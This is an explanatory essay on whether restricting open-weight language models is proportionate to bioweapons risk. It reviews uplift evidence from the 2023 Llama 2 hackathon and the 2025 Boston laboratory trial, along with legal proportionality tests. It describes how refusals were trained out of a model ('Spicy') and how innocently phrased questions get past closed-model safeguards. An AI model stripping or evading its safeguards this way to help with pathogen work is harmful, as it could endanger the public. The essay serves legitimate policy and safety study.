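# Is restricting open-weight language models a proportionate response to bioweapons risk?

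## Open weights, the steps to a biological weapon, and what "proportionate" means

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that the developer or its partners control, and people can use it only through a service. Since about 2023, researchers, companies and governments have disagreed over whether the law should restrict open-weight releases in case they help someone make a biological weapon.

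Supporters of restriction argue that a biological attack could kill many people and that a published model cannot be recalled. Opponents answer that a model speeds up only one step of a long process, and that open models do a great deal of good. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the signatories conceded "real and distinct risks" but argued that openness helps defenders find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic did not sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and said the opposite was at least as likely. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that restriction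 is the greater risk at present, because government limits would harm innovation and liberty.

The disagreement is partly about facts, and experiments can narrow that part. People also disagree because they compare the same model with different things, or use "proportionate" to mean little more than "sensible".

### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private, as most developers do.

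The developer of a closed-weight model can monitor the requests that reach its servers. In 2026 Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and CBS News notes that the closed system helped make the discovery possible. Besides training the model to decline dangerous questions, the developer can run separate filters over what users type and what the model returns. When it repairs a safeguard, it can update the system for every user at once. It can also cut off one customer or withdraw the model entirely.

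Publishing a model's weights ends these powers, some more completely than others. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that developers do not by default see what people do with an open model. If a customer rents the model from a specialised hosting company, the developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with the host, but this is not possible when the customer runs it on a private machine. Trained refusals come with the weights, but tests on the open models of 2026 found that users can remove them cheaply by further training. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, observe that download platforms can deter casual users by deleting a model, but a determined person finds a copy elsewhere or already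 has one.

This means a developer who wrongly withholds a model can still publish it later, losing the benefits it would have brought in the meantime, but can't reverse a mistaken release. Developers therefore have a reason to want more evidence before a release than before most product launches, though this doesn't establish how much more. That reason would matter little if the model added nothing to what attackers already had.

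Closed models are not fully secure either. Users sometimes get round their safeguards, and thieves could take the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. The features of open models that weaken control also make them useful. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and a scientist can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas the developer of a closed model might have retired it.

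### The attack pathway

The attack pathway is the series of steps from intending an attack to releasing a biological agent. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, describes getting information out of a model as one small step on that pathway. Someone first has to want to cause harm and plan how to do it. They must then obtain materials, design, build and test the agent, weaponise it (put it into a form that will spread or can be delivered), and release it. Guerra finds technical, operational and motivational barriers all along the pathway.

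A language model could help most where the obstacle is knowledge. During planning and design, it can gather scattered information and apply it to a particular question faster than a person could with a search engine. During building and testing, it can suggest why a procedure failed. Some of this comes close to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually acquire by doing. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. But a model can't supply the materials and equipment it advises on, or do the laboratory work itself. Guerra adds that a model might motivate someone to cause harm in the first place, a possibility that technical tests miss entirely.

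Specialised AI tools for biology are also in question. Developers train them on biological data to design molecules and proteins, and many are open-weight. People can increasingly operate these tools by writing ordinary sentences to a language model, which makes it harder to tell which of the two supplied the help.

Who gets help from AI matters as much as which step it helps with. Bengio and colleagues write that experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people quicker or lets novices attempt what they couldn't before. Guerra thinks that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state with its own weapons programme. If she is right, restrictions on open weights should be judged by their effect on individuals and small groups.

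Direct evidence is scarce because nobody can ethically, or in most places lawfully, ask volunteers to build a weapon. Researchers instead use harmless laboratory tasks or written tests. Each covers part of the pathway to a weapon, and none measures the chance of completing all of it.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other means available. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to that already present from existing models, the internet and other technology. Both depend on the baseline the analyst chooses.

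Suppose researchers give a harmless laboratory task to groups of 100 novices, and 40 people in the group with a new open-weight model complete it. These numbers are invented. Every group also has internet access, except the one with no tools.

| What the comparison group has | Successes in that group | Successes with the new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2 | 40 | 38 |
| The internet only | 20 | 40 | 20 |
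| A closed model with its safeguards on | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| An open model already released | 38 | 40 | 2 |

One person could truthfully report that the model raised success twentyfold, and another that it made almost no difference. The comparison with no tools is of little use for policy, since no government will remove the internet. The last row is the most relevant to a decision about this one release, because blocking the new model would leave the older open one in circulation. But a rule adopted early enough to keep the older model off the internet as well would have prevented 10 successes in every 100. A regulator judging releases one at a time and a legislator designing a lasting rule can therefore reach different answers from the same data without either being mistaken.

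The row for closed models also needs care. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe and ask analysts to examine how well its safeguards work. If novices often got past those safeguards, the 30 in the table would rise and the gap would shrink.

Small differences also add up. If five further releases each add 2 successes, the number rises from 40 to 50, and a regulator who considered only the latest increase would have approved every release. Bengio and colleagues raise this as a general problem with marginal risk, since each increase may look acceptable while the total becomes substantial.

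To get from uplift to risk, an analyst must estimate how many people would try, how many would get through the remaining steps, and what would stop them. Kapoor and colleagues propose a procedure for this. The analyst first describes the threat and the attacker's resources, then the risk and defences that exist without open models, then the evidence of what open models add. The last steps are to assess how easy it is to defend against the added risk and to state the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues say this is not a complete method for deciding on a release, because it neither weighs benefits against risks nor counts what society loses when a developer holds a model back.

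### Proportionality in four questions

Courts have a more exact use for the word "proportionate". The Canadian Supreme Court set out an influential test in *R v Oakes* in 1986, and British judges built on it. In UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler (App) v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a case about sanctions imposed after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the judges restated the version that Lord Sumption had given in 2013. Put in terms of open-weight models, it has four questions:

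1. How much harm is at stake, and is preventing it important enough to justify limiting people's freedom?
2. Would the restriction reduce that harm?
3. Would a milder measure do as well?
4. Are the losses acceptable, given everything learned from the other questions?

Hardly anyone disputes that preventing mass death is an important enough aim, but people disagree about how likely open models make such deaths. The legal test for whether a restriction would reduce the harm is easy to meet. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) explains that a government need only show that its measure logically furthers the aim. Mondaq's *Supreme Court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality* adds that, under the 2025 ruling, an aim of vital national importance can justify measures that advance it less directly. A restriction that lowered the risk slightly would probably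 pass this test, but a court would still consider the size of the reduction when weighing it against the losses.

Lord Reed, another of the judges in 2013, limited the question about milder measures to those that would not unacceptably compromise the aim. He also cautioned courts against redrawing every line that a legislature had drawn. Alternatives exist at other points on the pathway. RAND groups defences into control of dangerous information, control of physical materials, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack and trace its source. Some of these would also work against attackers who don't use open models.

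In the 2013 case, the British government had singled out one Iranian bank, Bank Mellat, for a special sanction, while judging ordinary sanctions and warnings sufficient for other banks that carried the same risk. Lord Sumption found no adequate explanation for the difference and held the measure disproportionate. A law that stopped open-weight releases but ignored closed-weight models giving the same help to the same people would invite a similar complaint. Its defenders would need to point to a real difference between the two, and the obvious candidate is that open weights can't be recalled once released.

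The court also looks at the evidence available at the hearing, even if the government acted years earlier. A restriction that was excessive for the weak models of 2023 could be justified for stronger ones. A restriction could also stop serving its purpose once several comparable open models exist, even if it made sense when there were none.

This test comes from human rights law. American courts, which would hear challenges to most of the proposals now under discussion, use different tests. It is useful outside court because it separates claims that people tend to treat as one, such as the claim that the danger is grave and the claim that a ban would do much to reduce it.

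### What a restriction can look like

The strictest restriction is a ban on release. A legislature could forbid the publication of certain weights outright or let an agency block particular models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that US Senate negotiators want the second option, along with a duty of care for AI firms. Export controls are a related measure, but *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they work only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

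A ban on use forbids some people to run a model but leaves its weights public. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that two House committee chairmen called for keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. Such a ban might improve cybersecurity, but it does almost nothing to prevent biological weapons, because a would-be attacker can run the models on other computers.

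Testing a model before release provides evidence for deciding whether to release it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a November 2026 bill that would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to examine powerful models for dangerous capabilities, including biological ones. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The June 2026 executive order provides only for voluntary access. For an open-weight model, testers have to find out what it can do after someone has altered it, as well as what it can do in its original form.

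Delayed or staged release widens access step by step. A developer might first offer the model through its own service, watch for misuse while it can still withdraw the model, and publish the weights later. This gives defenders time to prepare, but publishing the weights is still irreversible.

Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens. CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action* reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen has called for AI companies to be liable for any harm they do. But it is unclear who should be liable for an open-weight model that a stranger has modified, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit may deter developers less than the size of the harm would suggest.

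In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, compared several of these options. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, advised the government to monitor open weights rather than restrict them at that time, and to keep the option of restricting them later. The agency expected narrow restrictions on certain classes of model to have fewer drawbacks than broad ones. It also warned that the risks would persist despite US restrictions if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them too.

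## The Llama 2 experiment of 2023 and the "only one step" objection

In the autumn of 2023 a team that included researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether an open-weight model would help people find out how to obtain a pandemic virus. They used Llama 2, which Meta had published that July. The open models of 2026 are far more capable, so Llama 2's failures are a poor guide to theirs. But the experiment started an argument about what counts as evidence of danger, and both sides still make the same points about newer models.

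### Seventeen participants and two versions of a model

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, describe a hackathon, a short event at which people work intensively on one problem. The 17 participants had studied biology at college or graduate level. Each spent one to three hours trying to find out how to obtain and release a virus that had caused a pandemic and had since been reconstructed. The organisers told them to make their pretended bad intentions as obvious as possible.

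Every participant used two versions of Llama 2 side by side. Base was the model as Meta had published it, and Spicy was a version the organisers had altered to stop it refusing. Participants typed their questions into both, used either answer to decide what to ask next, and searched the web for papers and other material that the models could not supply.

To score the results, the team privately used published sources to work out several feasible routes to the virus and listed the key information each one required. They then compared this list with the participants' chat logs. Base usually refused, while Spicy gave some participants nearly all the key information. Nobody collected everything they needed, though one person came very close.

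The same people questioned both versions, so the experiment was a reasonable test of Meta's safeguards, and it showed that they gave little protection once someone had altered the model. But no group was limited to the web, so the experiment didn't measure uplift. The checklist also covered only information. Nobody did any laboratory work, and a participant with nearly all the information may still have been far from having a virus.

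Gopal and colleagues accepted that releasing the models of 2023 arguably did not yet do more harm than good. Their main conclusion was about future models, and they predicted without qualification that releasing these would do more harm than good, however well the developer had safeguarded them. They thought it necessary to avoid publishing the weights of such models, but they proposed a liability rule rather than a ban. They feared that existing and planned laws would hold only the unknown person who had altered a model responsible for a catastrophe. Under their rule, a developer that published weights, or let someone steal them, would be liable for damage above a set threshold, whoever had caused it. Their precedent was nuclear power, where plant owners pay for accidents regardless of fault. Developers would also have to buy insurance, and insurers would charge more for models with more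 dangerous biological capabilities.

### The missing internet-only group

In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous essayist 1a3orn (2023) treated the experiment as one example of a wider problem. The essay mainly criticized a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI that argued some highly capable models might be too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn looked up every source on biological risk they could find in the paper's citations. Several relied on a single earlier experiment, run by some of the researchers behind the Llama 2 study, in which three groups of students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Like the Llama 2 study, that experiment had no internet-only group.

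The best evidence 1a3orn found was a statement by Anthropic. Experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of the company's models, and Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small in 2023 but growing fairly fast. Anthropic didn't publish the data behind this judgement, so outsiders couldn't check what it meant by "small", or whether the experts had spent as long searching the web as questioning the models.

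1a3orn proposed two tests that any case for banning open models should pass. The model has to supply information that people cannot easily get elsewhere (the principle of substitution), and the lack of that information has to be a significant obstacle to making a weapon (the blocker principle). The Llama 2 study did not pass the first test, since the team had built its checklist from published sources and experts could evidently find everything without the model. The study needed to measure how much a less experienced person would find in three hours with a search engine, which nobody knew.

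Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They wrote that they weren't claiming models provide information people could not otherwise get. They argued that models simplify the information and gather it in one place, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. 1a3orn answered with a parody in which search engines arrived only in 2020 and worried biologists wrote the same passage, with "Google search" in place of language models and printed journals in place of the web. The passage reads just as well, but few people would accept it as a reason to outlaw search engines.

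The parody works against anyone who treats convenience as sufficient grounds for a ban, but it doesn't show that convenience is harmless. Someone who needs four months to find and understand scattered papers may give up in the second month, and a tool that does the job in an afternoon changes that outcome without adding any new facts. One commenter on the essay made roughly this point, that small inconveniences deter people more than one would expect. 1a3orn's own principle also allows for it, because it depends on whether people can get the information *easily*. The objection that the information was already public is therefore weaker than it sounds. The stronger objection is that the team didn't measure how much easier Llama 2 made the task.

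Critics also objected that the team had trained Spicy on published virology papers, besides removing its refusals. If the model had learned its virology from those papers, the experiment would have been partly a test of the papers. Afterwards, the team posted a revised version on 1 November 2023, which stated that the extra training had taught the model nothing and that Spicy behaved much like a version with only the refusals removed. 1a3orn pointed out that the team reported no experiment comparing the two.

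1a3orn also claimed that research of this kind could never have found open models to be safe, and noted that the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy had paid for much of it. The claim is too strong for the Llama 2 experiment. If Spicy had produced nonsense, the participants would have filled in little of the checklist, which would have been a reassuring result. The design's main weakness is that it could not distinguish a model that adds to the danger from one that repeats what a search engine would have found.

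### What one of the researchers conceded and defended

One of the paper's authors replied in the comments under *Propaganda or Science*, without speaking for the rest of the team. The author agreed that a group limited to Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it. The paper therefore did not establish that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The author also granted that the team might have been able to make the same case without an experiment, but thought policymakers would have found it less clear.

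Jeff Kaufman, who worked at SecureBio with some of the team, had made a similar criticism in a personal post, *Public Weights?* (2023). He liked several things about the paper but thought its authors had not decided what they were trying to communicate.

The author conceded nothing about future models, arguing that the essay treated a language model as a library, when it is closer to a cheap expert who can act as a tutor. The author recalled that, when starting out in a synthetic biology laboratory, most questions were about which method would show whether an experiment had worked, which a beginner would ask a senior graduate student. A model might answer these too, and its help would then extend beyond planning to the practical work, where many sceptics expect attackers to fail.

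1a3orn then asked whether people who were confident that models won't help with biological weapons would also bet that models will have almost no effect on pharmaceutical or general biological research over the next three to ten years. Those who wouldn't take that bet, 1a3orn argued, should explain what makes weapons different. 1a3orn declined to predict big breakthroughs but expected models to speed up laboratory work much as spreadsheets do, and thought that making everyone's work 40% faster, including terrorists', would be a reasonably good trade for the world.

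The challenge is a good one, but a pharmaceutical company can use faster advice immediately because it already has equipment, materials and trained staff. A beginner working alone lacks most of these and may gain much less from the same advice. The 40% trade is also weak because a small increase in the chance of a very large loss can outweigh many ordinary gains. Neither side supplied the numbers needed to tell whether it does here.

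1a3orn's best reply was that the liability rule covered only published weights, yet a person could put the graduate student's question to a closed model and get an answer, because the question isn't suspicious. 1a3orn estimated that people could phrase more than 80% of the relevant laboratory questions innocently. If the danger lies in ordinary technical help, a restriction on open weights leaves most of it in place. The author thought that safeguards on closed models and checks on customers' identities could deal with a significant share of the risk. Such measures could catch a customer whose questions looked harmless one by one but alarming as a series, which would be a real difference between open and closed models. The size of that difference depends on how often closed developers catch such people, and neither writer had figures for that.

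They also disagreed about whether the liability rule amounted to a ban. 1a3orn estimated that if the government had demanded catastrophe insurance from everyone releasing open-source software in 1995, 99.9% of it would never have appeared. Gopal and colleagues intended a much narrower rule that would cover only foreseeable catastrophes, so a model with no feasible path to one would cost nothing to insure. That would protect small developers if insurers could tell harmless models from dangerous ones. Otherwise, insurers might charge everyone a high premium or refuse cover, and the effect would be closer to what 1a3orn predicted.

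A second SecureBio employee said that some of what persuades biosecurity researchers is information they believe would be dangerous to publish, such as realistic ways for a non-expert to make a pathogen. This helps explain why their published arguments can look poorly supported. The employee admitted that researchers can misread a secret example, and that outsiders then can't correct the mistake. 1a3orn thought that anyone who wants laws passed on the basis of secret information should be exceptionally open about the rest of their reasoning, and should pay trusted opponents to work with them on the question. The employee pointed out that laws on spying and nuclear secrets also rest partly on undisclosed evidence. But those laws don't usually restrict something that millions of people use.

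One of 1a3orn's fears did not come true. In the comments, 1a3orn thought it quite possible that within two years governments would ban open models more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, because of biological risk. In July 2024 the NTIA advised monitoring open models rather than banning them, and in 2025 OpenAI published open weights.

### Six steps for showing added risk

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues chose one study for each of seven kinds of misuse, such as email scams and disinformation, and scored each study against the six steps of their framework for assessing marginal risk. They chose the Llama 2 study for biosecurity, and it completed one of the six steps.

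| Step | Verdict on the Llama 2 study |
|---|---|
| Threat | Clear: untrained individuals obtaining a pandemic pathogen |
| Existing risk without open models | Absent |
| Existing defences without open models | Partial: some obstacles, but nothing on controls over raw materials or DNA-making machines |
| Added risk from open models | Absent |
| Ease of defence against the added risk | Absent: proposals for liability and insurance, but no evidence that they would work |
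| Uncertainty and assumptions | Absent |

On added risk, Kapoor and colleagues faulted the study both for lacking an internet group and for discussing the safeguards of closed models without testing whether users could get round them. Their verdict on uncertainty seems a little harsh, since Gopal and colleagues did admit that current models were probably not yet too dangerous to release. But Gopal and colleagues did not explain how much better a model would have to become before it was too dangerous, or how the information already on the internet affected their conclusion.

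Kapoor and colleagues stated that a study with gaps like these may contain no errors, but doesn't show by itself that open models increase the risk. Six of the seven studies were incomplete in some way. The exception was an investigation of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which estimated how common such images were on the forums it examined, described the laws and filters already in use, and traced most of the generated images to one family of open models.

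That comparison is a little unfair to biosecurity. Investigators can count images that people have already made and shared, but a government would not want to wait until there were AI-assisted pandemics to count. Analysts of biological risk will therefore probably always have weaker evidence of added risk than analysts of a common crime. Their evidence could still have been much better than it was in 2023, since adding an internet-only group takes only some more volunteers and a few more hours.

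The framework doesn't always favour open models. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it, they found little added risk from automated searches for software flaws, but considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people. One of them worked at Meta, which made Llama 2, and another at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, but they wrote that their views were not necessarily those of their employers.

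By then, some studies had compared language models with the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cited two, published by RAND and OpenAI in January 2024, and reported that neither had found a significant increase in access to the information needed for a biological attack. There could still have been an effect too small for the studies to detect, and the results apply only to the models of that period. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more important that information might not be a major barrier to an attack, in which case the strongest defences might lie at later steps.

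### "Only one step"

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who called themselves practically a layman, turned that thought into an objection to restriction. They described making a biological weapon as a series of steps that are all getting easier, with language models greatly speeding up one of them. They agreed that publishing model weights therefore adds to the risk. But restricting the models for that reason alone seemed disproportionate to them, just as most people would think it disproportionate to restrict the internet heavily to stop terrorism.

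This objection is stronger than the claim that models don't help at all, because it could hold even if they do. It also seems like common sense that a model can't matter very much if it affects only one step in five. Whether that is right depends on how the steps combine, which the invented numbers below illustrate. They are not estimates of a real attack.

Suppose an attacker has to get through five steps, each with some chance of success if the earlier ones have worked. The chance of completing them all is the product:

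0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001

That is 1 in 1,000. If a model triples the chance of success at the third step alone, from 0.1 to 0.3, the overall chance also triples, to 0.003, or 3 in 1,000. The table shows what would happen if help with a single step made success at that step certain.

| Step | Chance of getting through | Overall chance if this step became certain |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.5 | 2 in 1,000 |
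| Obtaining materials | 0.2 | 5 in 1,000 |
| Making the agent | 0.1 | 10 in 1,000 |
| Putting it into a form that spreads | 0.2 | 5 in 1,000 |
| Releasing it | 0.5 | 2 in 1,000 |

Help with one step can multiply the overall chance of success by at most one divided by that step's present chance of success. Help with the hardest step could therefore multiply the danger by ten, while help with planning could at most double it. If planning already succeeded 90% of the time, perfecting it would increase the danger by only about 11%, because 1 ÷ 0.9 is about 1.11. If any step remains impossible for the attacker, the overall chance stays at zero, however much the model helps with the others.

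The chance of success at each step also varies from person to person. A trained virologist might already have a 90% chance at a step where a beginner has 10%, so the same model could help the beginner a great deal and the virologist hardly at all. The beginner may still fail at a later step because they lack equipment.

Now suppose that time is what counts. If a project takes 24 months and a model halves a two-month step, the project takes 23 months, a saving of about 4%. This supports the commenter's conclusion and fits the commenter's wording, which was about speed. Time matters to an attacker mainly because each month brings a chance of getting caught, running out of money or losing interest. If that chance were 5% a month, an attacker would have about a 29% chance of lasting 24 months and a 31% chance of lasting 23, so the shorter project would be only slightly more dangerous. The saving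 would be much larger if the model halved a year-long step, and it would disappear if the attacker could do the two-month step while waiting for something else.

1a3orn had used a similar example. If something other than knowledge makes up 99.9% of the difficulty of creating a weapon, a model can remove only 0.1% of the difficulty, and the danger hardly changes. The arithmetic is correct, but the 99.9% figure was hypothetical. To support the argument, 1a3orn mentioned a paper by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, who argued that developing a working weapon is a far bigger obstacle than knowing the basics of how to make one. This doesn't fully settle how much a model could help, since development is difficult partly because people don't know why an attempt has failed.

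The simple product leaves out several factors, some of which reduce the effect of a model's help and some of which increase it. Someone who fails at a step may be able to try again. With ten independent tries, a 10% chance per try becomes a 65% chance of at least one success, and a 30% chance becomes 97%. A model that triples the chance per try would then raise the chance of completing the step by only about half. But a model may also help with more than one step. If it raised the chance of completing each of two steps by half, the overall chance would be 2.25 times what it was.

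It might also affect how many people try. Gopal and colleagues thought that more people attempt a task when it looks feasible. In the invented example, twice as many attackers, each three times as likely to succeed, would mean six times as many successful attacks. Responding to a similar claim, 1a3orn had asked why language models in particular should make the work look easy, when videos, textbooks and beginners' gene-editing courses already exist. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about how attackers choose their methods.

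The "only one step" objection therefore doesn't settle the question until we know which step holds attackers back and how much a model helps with it. People disagreed about this in 2023. One commenter, who wrote the Llama 2 paper, thought that motivated people could get materials and equipment more easily than many assume, and that good advice would help them do experiments. Another, with a degree in molecular biology, thought the main barriers were practical, and that anyone able to follow a model's complicated instructions could probably have found the information without it. A laboratory trial in 2025 tested part of this disagreement.

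### Is restricting open models like restricting the internet?

The commenter's comparison with the internet is separate from the arithmetic. It is about the downsides of a restriction, and would still matter if models helped with the hardest step.

The comparison holds in some respects. The internet and open models are both general tools that nearly everyone uses for lawful purposes, so a heavy restriction on either would fall mostly on people who were never going to attack anyone. A supporter of open models, writing under *Propaganda or Science*, made the same point about paper and electric light, which are also useful in a weapons laboratory, and wanted evidence that AI is more useful for making biological weapons than for doing things in general. Someone else answered that the better comparison is between the help AI gives attackers and the help it gives defenders. That seems right, because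 a tool could help equally with everything and still cause more deaths if defenders couldn't keep up.

But the two restrictions are very different in size. If a government heavily restricted the internet, people would lose their email, banking and news. If it stopped the release of one open model, they would lose some benefits that a closed service cannot fully replace, but they would still have closed models and all the open ones already in circulation. A closer parallel would be an order to remove particular instructions from a website, which few people would call a restriction of the internet as a whole. The commenter's comparison is fairest when applied to a broad and lasting ban on capable open models.

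An open-weight model is also harder to control than a website. The owner of a website can take down a page, a search engine can stop listing it, and the police can ask a company for its records. None of these measures works on a model running on a private computer. However, people can keep copies of anything they have read online, so the scientific papers behind the team's checklist are as impossible to recall as Llama 2. In this respect, publishing a model is more like publishing a book than running a website, though a model can also answer questions about a failed experiment.

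The possible harm differs as well, since most terrorist attacks planned with the help of the internet kill far fewer people than a pandemic could. 1a3orn used the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, as a comparison, and suggested that if open models sped up cures for several cancers, even a hundred such attacks could easily be worth it. The Llama 2 paper's author replied that this was the wrong comparison, since a highly transmissible agent might need only one release to cause a pandemic. The answer depends largely on which example is chosen. A hundred attacks on the scale of 2001 would kill 500 people, while a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an attack that killed 10 million would mean an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Both the chance and the toll in the second example are invented, and using it against open models would also require knowing how much of that chance they were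 responsible for.

Gopal and colleagues wrote that societies do not give everyone access to nuclear reactors, even though open experimentation might improve them. This comparison is misleading in the opposite direction from the one with the internet. Hardly anyone has a personal use for a reactor, whereas a great many people have one for a language model, and a model contains only numbers, not dangerous material as a reactor does. 1a3orn drew the opposite conclusion from nuclear technology, noting that governments let people read textbooks on atomic physics but control refined uranium. That policy makes sense because uranium is so hard to get. It would also be a good policy for biology if materials were the main obstacle, but not if they were easy to buy and attackers mostly lacked the skill to use them.

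## The laboratory trial of 2025 and the dispute over hands-on skill

Laboratory trials can partly test whether would-be attackers mostly lack skill, and whether a language model can supply it. The largest public trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience tried to learn techniques like those needed to make a virus, and about half could use the best AI models of the time. The models made no clear difference to how many people completed the main tasks, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a worrying effect.

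### Planning studies in 2024

Earlier controlled studies tested only planning. RAND (2024) had 15 small teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the models dated from the summer of 2023. RAND's researchers wanted future tests to include more models and more people, and to reduce the random variation that could have hidden an effect.

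OpenAI gave written planning tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and let half of each group use GPT-4. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with the model among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could easily be due to chance.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review published in December 2024, concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully add to what an attacker could plan with the internet. During 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Almost all the public evidence still came from written work, however, and nobody knew how well good answers would translate into success in the laboratory.

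### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The team randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 were among the models available from the start, and GPT-5 was available for roughly the last two weeks. All the models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

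The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Together the tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used harmless substitutes and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could combine them into anything dangerous.

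Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose as their main measure the number of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff scored the samples without knowing which group had made them. The team lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the trial ended, but before learning who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, paid for part of the work and had a representative on the advisory board, though Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design.

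Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the model group (5.2%) completed the core tasks. The counts in this table follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues give for each task.

| Task | Internet only (of 76) | With models (of 77) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 59 | 63 | 1.05 |
| Growing human cells | 42 | 53 | 1.25 |
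| Assembling pieces of DNA | 14 | 12 | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 | 14 | 1.54 |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 5 | 8 | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.79 |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant when the team counted everyone. The team counted the 25 people who had dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group and 63% of the internet group successfully grew cells, a significant difference.

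### What nine successes can and cannot exclude

A trial can find no clear difference because none exists or because the trial is too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates on the core tasks of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the model group, or about 14 and 31 successes. The two groups had nine in total. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for the difference to pass the team's significance test. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

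The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. This means, roughly, that the data fit any effect from the models cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. Nine successes are far too few for the difference between 5.2% and 6.6% to prove that models don't help.

The result is more informative about the difference in percentage points, and makes it unlikely that the models raised the success rate by more than about seven points. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without the models and 27% with them, a difference of 15 points. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models could not quickly turn a large share of novices into competent laboratory workers.

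The trial is weaker evidence against the forecasters' ratio, since that ratio is 2.25 (27% to 12%), which is within the interval. The ratio is probably more useful for estimating the risk of an attack. A real attacker's chance of success is likely to be far below 6.6%, and a ratio carries over to a lower starting point better than a difference in percentage points does.

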